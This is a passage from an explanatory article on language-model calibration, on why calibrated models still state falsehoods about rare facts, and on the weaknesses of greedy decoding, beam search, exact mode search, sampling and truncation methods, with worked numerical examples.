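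Nobody can average exactly over all the settings of billions of parameters, so a common substitute is an ensemble. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues train several networks from different random starting points and average their probabilities. Suppose one network gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.1. Their logarithmic scores average −1.20, while the averaged probability of 0.5 scores −0.69. The ensemble can never score below the average of its members, because the logarithm is concave. Nakkiran and colleagues, summarizing earlier work on language models, report that ensembles tend to improve calibration and that Bayesian methods often do. Neither approach can supply a fact missing from the training text, and an ensemble multiplies the computation needed to train and run a model.

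Limited data also make it possible to train for too long. Once a network classifies all its training examples correctly, it can always raise its training score by becoming more confident, even while its score on new examples falls. Nakkiran and colleagues think this explains why some image classifiers, such as the 110-layer network that Guo and colleagues tested, are overconfident when base language models are not. Developers of language models stop training before the logarithmic score on held-out text gets worse, whereas developers of classifiers often continue because they care about the error rate, which may still be improving. If this explanation is right, the overconfidence comes from ignoring the logarithmic score on new data, not from using that score for training.

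### Why training on tokens can calibrate answers

The discussion so far concerns the probabilities of texts, and the training objective does not include meaning classes. Nakkiran and colleagues suggest why a model trained on tokens might still be calibrated over meaning classes.

Imagine a set of questions on which a model gives its favourite answer a probability of 0.7 but is right only 60% of the time. One could adjust the model by multiplying the probability of every text that expresses the favourite answer by 6/7, and that of every other text by 4/3. The probabilities still add up to one, the favourite answer now has 0.6, and the balance among its wordings is unchanged. When the favourite is right, the logarithmic score of the correct text changes by ln(6/7), or −0.154. When it is wrong, the score changes by ln(4/3), or +0.288. On average the adjustment gains

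0.6 × (−0.154) + 0.4 × 0.288 = 0.023.

So if a model's answers are miscalibrated, training has missed an available improvement in the ordinary text-level score. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model's confidence in its top answer is perfectly calibrated if and only if no adjustment of this type, with a size that depends only on that confidence, would improve the model's expected logarithmic score.

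They also prove an approximate version, which matters more in practice because no real model is perfect. For the logarithmic score, it implies that a calibration error of e leaves an available gain of at least 2e². An error of 0.10 leaves at least 0.02, and an error of 0.01 may leave as little as 0.0002. Training therefore has a reason to remove large errors and very little reason to remove small ones. (The Brier score is no better here. For a yes/no event, an error of 0.01 costs exactly 0.0002.)

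The rest of the explanation is partly conjecture. It assumes that training on a huge collection of text finds every improvement that is easy for the model to learn. The next question is when these adjustments are easy. A model generates a reply from left to right, so making "Paris" answers less likely requires changing the probabilities of the first token, which might be "Paris", "It's" or "The". To do that, the model has to predict, before it begins, how likely it is to end up saying Paris in some form. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that if this prediction is available at every point in the reply, a small addition to the network can carry out the adjustment, but they do not prove that training will find it. The model has to predict only its own answer, whether or not that answer is correct.

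This leads to three testable claims. Base models should be calibrated when they answer directly. Models need not be calibrated after reinforcement learning or preference training, since those methods do not maximize the logarithmic score. Calibration may also fail when a model reasons step by step before answering (chain of thought), because the model often cannot predict its answer before doing the reasoning.

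### What the experiments found

Nakkiran and colleagues tested open models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The models answered mathematics problems from GSM8K (grade-school level) and OpenMathInstruct-2 (mostly competition level), and factual questions from TriviaQA and SimpleQA. Each prompt contained five worked examples that showed the model whether to reply with a word or phrase, a full sentence or, in mathematics only, a chain of thought.

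They sorted 50 replies to each of up to 10,000 questions per dataset into meaning classes. For short or step-by-step mathematics replies, a program extracted the final answers and compared them as strings. They used another language model, Qwen3-14B, to reduce each full-sentence reply to a short answer and, for the factual questions, to determine which answers matched. They took the most common class as the model's prediction and its share of the 50 replies as the confidence. For example, if the answer is Paris in 35 replies, Rome in ten and Berlin in five, the prediction is Paris with a confidence of 0.7. They measured the gap between confidence and accuracy with a smoothed version of the expected calibration error, which avoids hard boundaries between bins.

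Base models that answered directly were well calibrated whether they replied in a phrase or in a sentence. On OpenMathInstruct-2, the base versions of Qwen3 with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters had calibration errors between 0.017 and 0.031. Earlier studies had found that larger models were better calibrated on multiple-choice questions, but here size made no visible difference, and even models with under a billion parameters did well.

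With a chain of thought, the errors of the same three base models rose to between 0.20 and 0.23, and the models were *under*confident. On GSM8K, their most common answer was almost always right but often made up only a modest share of the replies. If 30 of 50 replies agree on a number and the others scatter, the confidence is 0.6, although the answer is nearly certain to be correct. Choosing the most common answer therefore works well with such a model, but its vote share understates the probability that the answer is correct.

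Post-trained models were sometimes extremely overconfident. For the post-trained versions of the three Qwen3 models, errors ranged from 0.10 to 0.95, depending on the style of reply. A model can have an error of 0.95 only if it gives nearly the same answer every time and is nearly always wrong. Every size of post-trained Qwen3 tested, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, had some errors of about 0.9 or above, so the format of the replies or the way answers were extracted may be partly responsible.

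A cleaner comparison used three versions of Mistral-7B. The base model and a version trained further on example replies were both better calibrated than a third version, which had also been trained on pairs of preferred and rejected replies, using direct preference optimization. Training on example replies maximizes the logarithmic score and preference optimization doesn't, so the result fits the theory. It also suggests that the later conference abstract by Nakkiran and colleagues is too broad in saying that "instruction-tuning procedures" break calibration, since one such procedure harmed calibration much less than the other. However, the comparison covers only one family of models.

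In the most direct test of the mechanism, five Qwen2.5 base models were each given a small set of extra weights, which were trained to predict, from the question alone, the distribution of answers that the original model gave on GSM8K. Each model was tested with three styles of reply, for 15 cases in total. The original model was well calibrated where this distribution was easy to learn and had a large calibration error where it was hard to learn, mainly with chains of thought. These results support the theory, and they could have contradicted it. But 15 cases from one model family are modest evidence, and chains of thought differ from direct answers in other ways too.

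### How far the result reaches

The finding concerns one kind of calibration, how closely the largest class's share of repeated samples matches that class's accuracy. It doesn't show whether the base models would state sensible probabilities when asked. The largest share in 50 replies also slightly overestimates the largest probability on average, because a class with a nearly equal probability sometimes appears more often by chance.

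The experiments check calibration only for the top answer, so they can't detect errors in the other probabilities. This is a more serious limit for anyone interested in alternative outputs. Nakkiran and colleagues doubt that their mechanism extends to the whole distribution, because the number of possible adjustments becomes too large for a model to learn from its data. With many classes, even measuring full calibration would be impractical.

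Multiple-choice questions allow a somewhat broader check, because a model's probabilities for all the options are available. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared six pairs of base and post-trained models on MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects. They treated each of the four options as a separate prediction, so the probabilities of wrong options also counted. The expected calibration error ranged from 0.04 to 0.10 for the base models and from 0.11 to 0.42 for the post-trained models in their usual chat format. This supports the idea that base models give sensible probabilities to more than their first choice, though errors on different options can cancel when they fall into the same bin.

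It is less clear whether models are calibrated on longer answers. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (Cruz et al., 2026) describes calibration over meaning classes in multi-step reasoning as an open question, and the chain-of-thought results give reason to doubt that it holds there.

### Why a calibrated model can state falsehoods

Good calibration might seem to protect against invented facts. Kalai and Vempala proved that, for one type of fact, it guarantees them.

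The argument concerns arbitrary facts, which no one can work out from a rule. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) gives the example of the year *The Shining* was published, which a model can learn only from text that states it. A systematic fact, such as 572 being less than 120,523, follows from rules that a model could learn.

Suppose the training text consists of ten posts about what people had for lunch. One fact appears four times, another appears three times, and three more appear once each. Kalai and Vempala call the fraction of posts whose facts appear exactly once, here 3/10, the monofact rate. I. J. Good showed in 1953 that this rate estimates the chance that the next post will report something new, though with only ten posts the estimate is very rough. A model that only repeated the five known facts would give them a total probability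 of 1, although they account for only about 70% of future posts. To match the source, it has to devote about 30% of its output to lunches that don't appear in the training text. The text doesn't show which of these took place, and for every lunch that someone ate there are thousands that they didn't, so nearly all of that 30% will be false.

Kalai and Vempala call a model calibrated if the statements it generates with probability z have an average frequency of z in the source text. This differs from the earlier sections, where calibration compared a model's confidence with how often it was right.

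The theorem covers a simplified world. Each document contains at most one fact, all the training documents are true, and the model generates text without a prompt. After training, every unseen statement is equally likely to be true and has the same expected frequency. Then, for any training method and with probability at least 1 − δ,

H ≥ M − C − 3r/δ − √(6 ln(6/δ)/n).

H is the share of generated statements that are false, M is the monofact rate, C is the miscalibration, r is an upper limit on the ratio of true statements to false ones, and n is the number of training documents.

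If 200,000 of a million documents each contain a fact that appears nowhere else, M is 0.20. With at least a million plausible falsehoods for every truth and δ = 0.01, the third term is 0.0003 and the last is 0.006. A perfectly calibrated model must then produce falsehoods at least 19% of the time. With a miscalibration of 0.05, the minimum falls to 14%, and at 0.20 the bound no longer guarantees any falsehoods.

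The bound cannot be made much stronger in general. Kalai and Vempala describe a simple program that picks a random known fact 80% of the time and a random unseen statement the other 20%. The program is a terrible language model, but with high probability it is almost perfectly calibrated, and it produces falsehoods no more than 20% of the time.

The theorem does not explain many errors, such as wrong sums. It also does not explain why models invent references to articles, since most articles appear in several places online. Kalai and Vempala suggest other causes for these errors, such as limited capacity.

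### Objections and extensions

The bound depends heavily on the assumption that all unseen statements have the same expected frequency. Without it, Kalai and Vempala obtain a weaker bound in which the third term is multiplied by the number of documents. In the example above, that term would grow from 0.0003 to 300, making the bound uninformative. This left open the possibility that enough data would eliminate the problem.

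Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, close that gap with a simpler quantity, the innovation rate, which is the probability that a model generates a statement absent from its training data. Suppose nothing distinguishes true unseen statements from false ones, and only one in a million is true. If 20% of a model's output is unseen statements, nearly all of that 20% will be false, regardless of the model's calibration or the size of its training set. Calibration matters only because it forces the model to generate unseen statements when the training text is incomplete. Making a model less calibrated will therefore reduce its falsehoods only if it also makes the model generate fewer unseen statements.

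This result depends on the peculiar definition of truth that Das and Srivastava use, in which a statement is a fact if the source could have produced it. Under this definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it says something absent from Wikipedia, even if it correctly works out a new sum. The conclusion is convincing for facts like someone's birthday or what they ate for lunch, but it doesn't count against models that reach new answers by reasoning.

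*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) examines the relationship experimentally and notes that the last two terms of the bound are negligible at realistic data sizes, so the monofact rate and miscalibration determine its value. It also describes a 2025 generalization, in which the rate of false output is at least twice the rate at which the model misclassifies statements as valid or invalid, minus terms for calibration. If a model misclassifies 10% of statements, at least 20% of its output will be false, minus those terms. This version doesn't rely on facts that appear only once.

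Kalai and Vempala's theorem is about random draws from a predictive model, which a program doesn't have to output. Suppose the training text never mentions a certain person's birthday. A model that gives each of 365 days the same probability, about 0.3%, is calibrated in both senses, but a random draw from it will be wrong 364 times out of 365. A program that answers only when the top probability exceeds 50% would output "I don't know" instead. Its output would no longer resemble the source text, so Kalai and Vempala would class the program as miscalibrated, but the model's probabilities would be as accurate as before. Kalai and Vempala deny that falsehoods are inevitable, and mention post-training and looking facts up in a database as remedies.

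### What the logarithmic score is responsible for

Maximum likelihood gets more blame than it deserves. The logarithmic score is clearly at fault in one respect: when a model cannot fit all the observed outputs, the score rewards covering every one of them, which can put a lot of probability on outputs that never occur. A different score would only change which error such a model makes.

Overconfidence after training on a handful of examples comes from having too little data and relying on a single fit. Training for too long also causes overconfidence. Models produce false statements about rare facts because the training text is incomplete and because someone chose to present a sample from the model as an assertion. Many chat models become overconfident after the base model is finished, during further training that often uses an objective other than maximum likelihood.

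The evidence on base models' calibration is strongest for short, direct answers and for the top answer. Few studies outside multiple-choice exams have tested whether the models' second and third choices also have the right probabilities, and the theory gives little reason to assume they do.

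## What is lost when one output stands for the whole distribution?

A model with perfect probabilities can still leave its users badly informed if it gives them only one output. Consider again the patients whose symptoms fit diseases A, B and C with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A program that always returns the most probable diagnosis will diagnose all of them with A, although about 50 in every 100 have B or C. The loss can be worse with free text, because the most probable output may not express the most probable answer.

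### Greedy decoding and beam search

A model can produce far too many texts to check them all for the mode, so decoding programs usually approximate it. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at each step until it reaches the marker that ends the reply. In the Big Bird illustration from Aziz and Eikema, greedy decoding starts with "it", the most probable first token, and produces "It was Elmo". "Elmo did it" and the empty reply are both more probable as whole texts, but greedy decoding never reaches them because neither starts with "it".

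Beam search extends several partial texts at once. At each step it extends each text with every token in the vocabulary and keeps the n most probable results, where n is the beam size. It stops when the most probable text on its list is complete. Greedy decoding is beam search with a beam size of one. In the illustration, a beam size of two would keep "it" and one of the two first tokens with probability 0.1 ("Grover" and "for"). It would discard "Elmo" (0.05) and the end marker (0.0085), so it would miss the same two replies. Comparing first tokens understates the empty reply's relative probability, because its 0.0085 is final, while the 0.15 for "it" shrinks with every token that follows.

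### The most probable wording can carry the less probable answer

Suppose a model gives answer A a total probability of 0.6, spread over six wordings with 0.1 each. Answer B has the other 0.4, in one wording with 0.25 and another with 0.15. The mode is the first wording of B. If the model is calibrated over answers, the mode is right 40% of the time, while A is right 60% of the time. Searching more thoroughly for the mode doesn't help, because the mode is a wording of B. Greedy decoding might do better. If all six wordings of A begin with the same word and neither wording of B does, that word has a probability of 0.6, and greedy decoding will follow it to A.

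Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) described this problem for multiple-choice questions in *Surface Form Competition*. If a model splits its probability between "computer" and "PC" and only "computer" is among the options, a wrong option can rank first. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) shows that this splitting cannot change which option ranks first if all the strings that aren't options have less total probability than the gap between the top two options.

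If the options in the example are the likeliest wording of each answer, the gap between them is 0.25 − 0.10 = 0.15. The other wordings hold 0.65, which is more than the gap, so the test fails. Now suppose a prompt leads the model to use the listed wordings, with probabilities 0.55 and 0.38. Only 0.07 is left for everything else, which is less than the gap of 0.17. The first option would stay ahead even if all of the 0.07 belonged to the second.

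### Exact search in machine translation

The best-known evidence against using the mode comes from old translation models. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, found a practical way to compute the exact mode. Their program starts with the translation that beam search finds and then explores the alternatives. Because a partial translation can only become less probable as it grows, the program can abandon one as soon as it is less probable than the best complete translation so far. They ran it on 2,169 English sentences with an English-to-German model and scored the results with BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

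| Search method | Sentences where it missed the mode | Empty translations | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 73.6% | 0% | 29.3 |
| Beam search, size 10 | 57.7% | 0% | 30.3 |
| Exact search | 0% | 51.8% | 2.1 |

For more than half of the sentences, including almost every sentence longer than 40 tokens, the model's most probable translation was an empty string. Beam search worked well only because it usually failed to find the most probable translation, and very large beams made the translations too short.

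Suppose a good 30-token translation has a probability of 0.8 at every token. Its total probability is 0.8³⁰, or about 0.0012. An empty translation with a probability of 0.002 would be more probable, even though only about one in 500 random draws from the model would be empty.

Stahlberg and Byrne blamed the model's failure to ensure that a translation covers the content of the source sentence. Better models seem to help, since the empty translation was the most probable one for only 25.8% of the sentences with a stronger model. They also restricted exact search to translations as long as the human one, which was feasible for roughly half of the sentences. This gave a BLEU score of 37.9, against 37.0 for beam search, so the most probable translation of that length was a good one.

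Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, replied that the decision to look for the mode was more to blame than the model or maximum-likelihood training. They trained models to translate English to and from German, Nepali and Sinhala, and drew 1,000 random translations of each sentence. On held-out sentences from the same sources as the training data, the distinct translations covered, on average, between 16.4% and 57.8% of the model's probability, depending on the languages. On other test sentences in Nepali and Sinhala, they covered less than 1%.

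For 37% of the held-out English sentences that the model translated into German, all 1,000 translations were different. That would be unlikely if any translation had a probability of even 0.5%. The empty translation appeared at least once for between 7.2% and 29.1% of the held-out sentences, and in those cases it appeared 1.2 times on average. So even where the empty translation is the mode, it typically has a probability of about one in a thousand.

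Eikema and Aziz also compared the random translations with human ones on length, word frequencies and the frequencies of word pairs. The random translations matched the human statistics reasonably well, while the beam-search translations differed more and were usually too short. Always choosing the more common alternative would be expected to distort these statistics, just as always diagnosing A would remove B and C from the records.

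These results support the previous section's conclusion that maximum likelihood is blamed too much, but they do not show that a random draw is a good translation. On METEOR, another measure of overlap with human translations, single draws averaged 22.4 on the test sentences and beam search averaged 28.6.

### Why a perfect model can have a bad mode

*MAP's not dead yet* (Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel, 2023) shows that a model can have a useless mode without making any error. Suppose a sentence has 20 equally good translations, and a fraction ε of the training examples contain one of ten bad outputs instead. Each good translation has probability (1 − ε)/20 and each bad output has probability ε/10, so the mode is good as long as ε is below 1/3. A scientific abstract might have 2¹⁰⁰ equally good versions, in which case the mode is good only if ε is below 7.9 × 10⁻³⁰. If one training example in a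 trillion is bad, a perfect model must then have a bad mode, but a user who samples from it would see a bad output only once in a trillion times.

The mode can also be better than a random draw. Suppose the training data consist of 100-word stories in which each word has a one-in-ten chance of being misspelled. A random draw from a perfect model contains ten errors on average, and only about one in 38,000 has none. (Yoshida and colleagues give this figure as 10⁻¹⁰⁰, but that is the chance that every word is misspelled.) The mode has no errors, because the correct spelling of each word is more probable than any misspelling. The quality of the mode therefore depends on whether the bad outputs are few and repetitive or many and varied.

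The same paper reports exact modes for three language models with about 7 billion parameters: the base model LLaMA and two versions trained to follow instructions, Alpaca and Guanaco. The mode was empty for 70.7% of 1,000 instructions with LLaMA, 16% with Alpaca and 7.7% with Guanaco. Some non-empty modes had other faults, such as repeating the prompt, but many were good. Most of the instructions for which LLaMA had a non-empty mode were factual questions with a single answer.

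Yoshida and colleagues conclude that neither scale nor further training removes the problem, though instruction training made empty modes much rarer in their results. The rate reported for LLaMA may be too high, since they prompted it in a format meant for Alpaca. These models date from 2023 and are small by current standards, so the percentages may not hold for newer ones, but the argument about good answers outnumbering bad ones doesn't depend on a model's size.

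### Choosing the most useful output

If the mode isn't always the right choice, something else has to determine which output to show. Decision theory starts from how useful an output would be. Let u(h, y) be the usefulness of output h when the right output is y. A program that doesn't know y can use the model's probabilities and choose the h with the highest expected usefulness,

U(h) = Σ p(y) u(h, y),

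where the sum runs over all possible right outputs y. Suppose an output is worth 1 if it matches the right one exactly and 0 if it doesn't. Only the term with y = h remains, so U(h) = p(h), and the best choice is the mode. Searching for the mode thus treats a translation that differs from the right one by a single harmless word as worthless. If some wrong outputs are more useful than others, the mode may still be the best choice, but nothing guarantees it.

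Researchers call this approach minimum Bayes risk decoding, because maximizing expected usefulness is the same as minimizing expected loss, or risk. Aziz and Eikema use the Dutch sentence "Het is mooi weer vandaag" as an example. Suppose a model considers only four translations, with the probabilities in the table, and usefulness is a similarity score between 0 and 1.

| Candidate | Probability | Usefulness if 1 is right | If 2 is right | If 3 is right | If 4 is right | Expected usefulness |
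|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. (empty) | 0.30 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 |
| 2. The weather is beautiful today | 0.25 | 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.59 |
| 3. The weather is nice today | 0.25 | 0 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.9 | **0.63** |
| 4. It's nice weather today | 0.20 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.60 |

The third candidate scores 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 1 + 0.20 × 0.9 = 0.63. The empty translation is the most probable output but scores lowest, because it resembles none of the others. Each of the three real translations scores higher because it is similar to the other two.

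A real model has too many possible outputs to list, so Eikema and Aziz approximate the distribution with random samples. Their program draws, say, 30 translations, scores each by its average similarity to the others, and returns the one with the highest average. The samples are both the candidates and the stand-ins for the correct translation, which is unknown. An occasional empty sample does little harm because it is unlike the others and so scores low.

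With 30 samples, this method scored 28.8 on METEOR across test sentences in six translation directions, against 28.6 for beam search. It did better than beam search when translating from English into Nepali and Sinhala, but clearly worse from English into German (31.5 against 34.9). The method also used METEOR to measure similarity, which gives it an advantage when METEOR is the evaluation metric. Picking the best of the 30 samples by comparing them with the human translation would have scored 32.0, so good translations were often available but hard to identify.

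Later results are more favourable to minimum Bayes risk decoding. According to Aziz and Eikema, it beats beam search in translation when a neural network trained to judge translations measures the similarity between outputs. They also list successes in summarization and in following instructions. The main drawback is the amount of computation, since 30 samples require 30 runs of the model and hundreds of comparisons. Some developers avoid this by training a model to imitate the chosen outputs, after which greedy decoding is enough. This training changes the model's probabilities, so a calibrated model may lose its calibration.

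### Majority voting over sampled answers

For questions with a definite answer, it is natural to count an output as worth 1 if it gives the right answer in any wording and 0 otherwise. The expected usefulness of a reply is then the total probability of its meaning class. In the earlier example, every wording of A scores 0.6 and every wording of B scores 0.4, so A wins. When the probabilities are estimated from samples, this method amounts to asking the model many times and returning the most common answer, which is majority voting, often called self-consistency.

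A majority vote needs enough samples to reliably pick the most probable answer. If answer A has a probability of 0.6 and answer B has 0.4, a single sample gives A 60% of the time. A majority of 11 samples gives A about 75% of the time, and a majority of 51 about 93%. If one answer has a probability of 0.95, a single sample is nearly always enough.

The best single output depends on the kind of answer. Tomov, Fuchsgruber and Günnemann (2026), in *Task-Awareness Improves LLM Generations and Uncertainty*, convert each sampled reply into a simpler object, such as a set of names or a list of relations between people and places, and work out the best output for each kind of object. If the answer is a set and every missing or extra item carries the same penalty, the best set consists of the items that have at least a one-half probability of being in the answer.

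Suppose a model answers "Which oceans border the USA?" three times, with "Pacific and Atlantic", "Pacific and Arctic", and "Atlantic and Arctic". Each ocean appears in two of the three replies, so the best answer names all three, although no single reply did. That answer is also correct, because Alaska borders the Arctic Ocean. Tomov and colleagues report that answers built this way consistently outperformed beam search in question answering, summarization and translation.

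They also use the remaining risk as a measure of uncertainty. If A wins a vote with 60%, the risk is 0.4. When a question has only one right answer, the probability that a random reply from the model is wrong is at least as high as this risk. A high risk is therefore a reliable warning, but a low risk doesn't guarantee a right answer, because the samples may agree on a wrong one. All of these methods take the model's probabilities as given, so if the probabilities for A and B are wrong, choosing the most useful output under them won't correct them.

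### When the mode is good enough

The mode works well for tasks with few acceptable outputs. Stahlberg, Kulikov and Kumar (2022), in *Uncertainty Determines the Adequacy of the Mode and the Tractability of Decoding*, used the same kind of neural network for translation and for correcting grammatical errors, where most sentences have only a few sensible corrections. In grammar correction, the mode held 40% of the probability on average, beam sizes above 10 always found it, and larger beams didn't reduce quality. In translation, a beam size of 500 still missed the mode for more than 20% of sentences, and quality fell sharply once the beam size exceeded 4.

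The same pattern held within each task. The more human translators disagreed about a sentence, the less total probability the model's 100 best translations covered (a rank correlation of −0.53). A developer could therefore use the variety of human answers to judge how much to trust the model's most probable output.

Beam search also remains useful for translation with newer language models. *Beyond Decoder-only* (2025) compared a beam of five with random sampling adjusted to favour probable tokens, and found beam search was slower but consistently gave better translations. This isn't evidence that the exact mode is a good translation, since a small beam often misses it.

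### Measuring uncertainty from one output

A single output can also carry information about uncertainty if its probability is reported with it. *Rethinking Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs* (Aichberger, Schweighofer and Hochreiter, 2024) derives this kind of uncertainty measure from scoring rules, starting from a model's expected loss if outcomes followed its own distribution. Under the logarithmic score, this expected loss is the entropy, −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, which depends on the probabilities of all possible outputs. Under the zero-one score, which depends only on whether the most likely output is correct, it is 1 − p(mode).

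The zero-one measure requires only the probability of the most likely output. Finding that output exactly takes too much computation, so Aichberger and colleagues use the greedy output instead and report the negative logarithm of its probability, which ranks outputs in the same order. The usual alternatives estimate entropy from about ten samples, and one of them, semantic entropy, first groups the samples by meaning. In a simulation with short texts and a 20-token vocabulary, where the true values were known, the greedy output's probability was usually close to that of the most likely output, whereas entropy estimates from a few samples varied widely.

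They tested the measure on six models from the Llama-3.1 and Falcon Mamba families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, half base models and half instruction-tuned. The models answered trivia questions, elementary mathematics problems and questions people had typed into Google, either in a short phrase or in a full sentence. They judged the measure by how often a randomly chosen wrong answer received a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect measure would score 1.

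The single-output measure averaged 0.721, and the best alternative, a form of semantic entropy based on ten samples, averaged 0.707. The single-output measure came first in 13 of the 18 combinations of model, answer length and grading method, but its lead was statistically significant in only five. It did worse than sampling in all three combinations for the 70-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model and on full-sentence answers from both Falcon Mamba models. No method did well on full-sentence answers, where the best results were between 0.60 and 0.65. The safer conclusion is that one greedy output performs about as well as ten samples on short factual answers and takes a fraction of the computation.

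The test covers only ranking, a weaker property than calibration. Squaring every probability would leave the ranking unchanged but make most of the probabilities wrong. The measure also ignores meaning, as Aichberger and colleagues acknowledge. A model that is 60% sure of A but splits that probability evenly over six wordings would appear only 10% sure. Aichberger and colleagues did not test texts longer than a sentence or questions chosen for having several right answers, the cases where the mode is most likely to mislead.

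Even a perfectly calibrated probability for the top answer leaves out the alternatives, so a doctor given only "diagnosis A, 50%" can't tell whether to test for diagnosis C. Some recent training methods address this by having the model list several answers with a probability for each.

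## Why is sampling from the model not enough?

Sampling from the model's probabilities avoids the defects of the mode. If those probabilities were exactly right, the sampled texts would be as varied and as sensible as the training text. But they never are, and the longer the text, the more likely it is that small errors in the probabilities will spoil it.

### A small error at every step

Suppose a model has a 1% chance at each step of sampling a token that no sensible writer would use there. The chance that a 200-token text contains no such token is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. For 1,000 tokens, it is about one in 23,000.

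An error of this size barely changes the logarithmic score. *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (Hewitt, Manning and Liang, 2022) treats a model's next-token distribution as a mixture of the true distribution and a nearly uniform one. If the uniform part has a weight of 1%, every token keeps at least 99% of its true probability, so the score falls by at most about 0.01 per token. The uniform part also prevents the infinite penalty for giving zero probability to a token that occurs. It therefore helps when the model is scored on existing text, even though it makes generated text worse.

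One bad token also makes others more likely, because the model reads its own output as context. Hewitt and colleagues show this with an old kind of model that predicts each word from the previous four. Once it generates a word that never followed those four in training, it has no counts for the new context, so it continues with gibberish.

*The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) found a milder form of the problem in GPT-2 Large (762 million parameters). Perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among at each step, was 12.4 for human text and 22.7 for text sampled from the model. Greedy decoding produced text whose perplexity was too low, at 1.5, and 74% of its passages ended in a repeating loop.

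### Entropy calibration

Braverman, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models*, turned this kind of comparison into a definition of calibration for whole texts. A model's log loss is its logarithmic score on human text with the sign reversed. Its entropy is the same quantity averaged over texts that the model itself generates. A model is entropy calibrated if the two are equal:

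average of −ln p(text) over the model's texts = average of −ln p(text) over human texts.

For the three diseases, a model that reports the true probabilities has an entropy and a log loss of 1.03. The overconfident report (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) has an entropy of 0.64 but a log loss of 1.26. Entropy calibration compares expected log loss (the entropy) with actual log loss, much as ordinary calibration compares confidence with accuracy.

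A useless model can easily be entropy-calibrated, just as it can easily have a low expected calibration error. Giving every disease a probability of 1/3 makes both the entropy and the log loss 1.10, whatever the true frequencies are. The definition also uses averages, so too much uncertainty on some prompts can cancel too little on others. Entropy calibration therefore needs to be considered alongside the log loss.

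Braverman and colleagues found that GPT-2 had a perplexity of 23.7 on human text and 61.2 on its own long generations. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, repeated the comparison with base models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Pythia families, ranging from 0.4 to 72 billion parameters. The models continued Wikipedia articles, stories and solutions to programming problems, with 5,000 examples per dataset. Each continuation started from 128 tokens of human text and ran to at most 1,024 tokens. As the text went on, the loss per token on human text stayed level or fell slightly, while the entropy per token on the models' own text kept rising.

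Larger models were not much better calibrated on prose. In the two newer families, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3, the fitted trends imply that a model ten times larger has about 25% less calibration error on prose and a little over 50% less on code. In the two older families, size made almost no difference on prose.

Cao and colleagues explain this with a simplified model that goes off the rails whenever it generates a token it saw only once in training. The chance of that at each step is the share of training tokens that occurred exactly once, much like the monofact rate in Kalai and Vempala's theorem. If the i-th most common token has a frequency proportional to 1/i^α, this share shrinks with the number of training tokens m as

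m^(1/α − 1).

With α = 1.5, the value measured for code, ten times as much data cuts the share by about half. With α close to 1, as in the articles and stories, the exponent is close to zero, because more text keeps bringing in new rare words. The predicted exponents are fairly close to the observed ones, but three datasets are weak evidence for a law. Only the Pythia developers have published full training details, so the larger models may differ from the smaller ones in ways other than size.

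### Temperature, top-k and nucleus sampling

The standard remedy is to alter the probabilities before sampling. A temperature T raises every probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one, so values below 1 favour tokens that were already likely. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens. Nucleus (or top-p) sampling, introduced by Holtzman and colleagues, keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities sum to at least p.

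The table shows what each procedure does to the three diagnoses if each is a single token and the model's original probabilities are right.

| Procedure | Probabilities for A, B, C | Expected logarithmic score | Expected Brier reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.500, 0.300, 0.200 | −1.03 | 0.38 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.658, 0.237, 0.105 | −1.09 | 0.34 |
| Temperature 2 | 0.415, 0.322, 0.263 | −1.05 | 0.37 |
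| Top-k, k = 2 | 0.625, 0.375, 0 | −∞ | 0.32 |
| Nucleus, p = 0.7 | 0.625, 0.375, 0 | −∞ | 0.32 |
| Nucleus, p = 0.9 | 0.500, 0.300, 0.200 | −1.03 | 0.38 |

No procedure can improve on the true probabilities, but adjusting a wrong forecast can bring it closer to them. If the model had reported (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), a temperature of 2 would change the forecast to (0.586, 0.207, 0.207) and raise the expected logarithmic score from −1.26 to −1.05.

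In free text, truncation targets errors in the long tail of tens of thousands of unlikely tokens. Nucleus sampling with p = 0.95 lowered the perplexity of GPT-2 Large's text to 13.1, close to the 12.4 of human text, while top-k sampling with k = 40 lowered it to 6.9. A fixed k is hard to choose because some contexts allow thousands of next words and others only a few.

Nucleus sampling can also cut too much. Hewitt and colleagues point out that GPT-2 Large gives "Trump" a probability of 0.96 when a document starts with "Donald", so p = 0.95 removes every other continuation. They prefer to keep every token above a small probability threshold, which they lower when many words are plausible. *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Finlayson, Koller and colleagues, 2023) proved that cutting off tokens below a threshold can guarantee that every sampled token has a nonzero true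 probability. The remaining tokens can still be sampled at the wrong frequencies.

When Cao and colleagues lowered the temperature to between 0.95 and 0.8, entropy fell towards the log loss, but the log loss rose. They treat this rise as a loss of diversity, because a model can keep log loss low only by giving reasonable probability to everything people write. Instruction tuning mostly had the same two effects.

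### Correcting the entropy without losing diversity

In principle, a model can avoid this trade-off. Braverman and colleagues apply the temperature to whole texts instead of single tokens:

new p(text) = p(text)^a ÷ Z,

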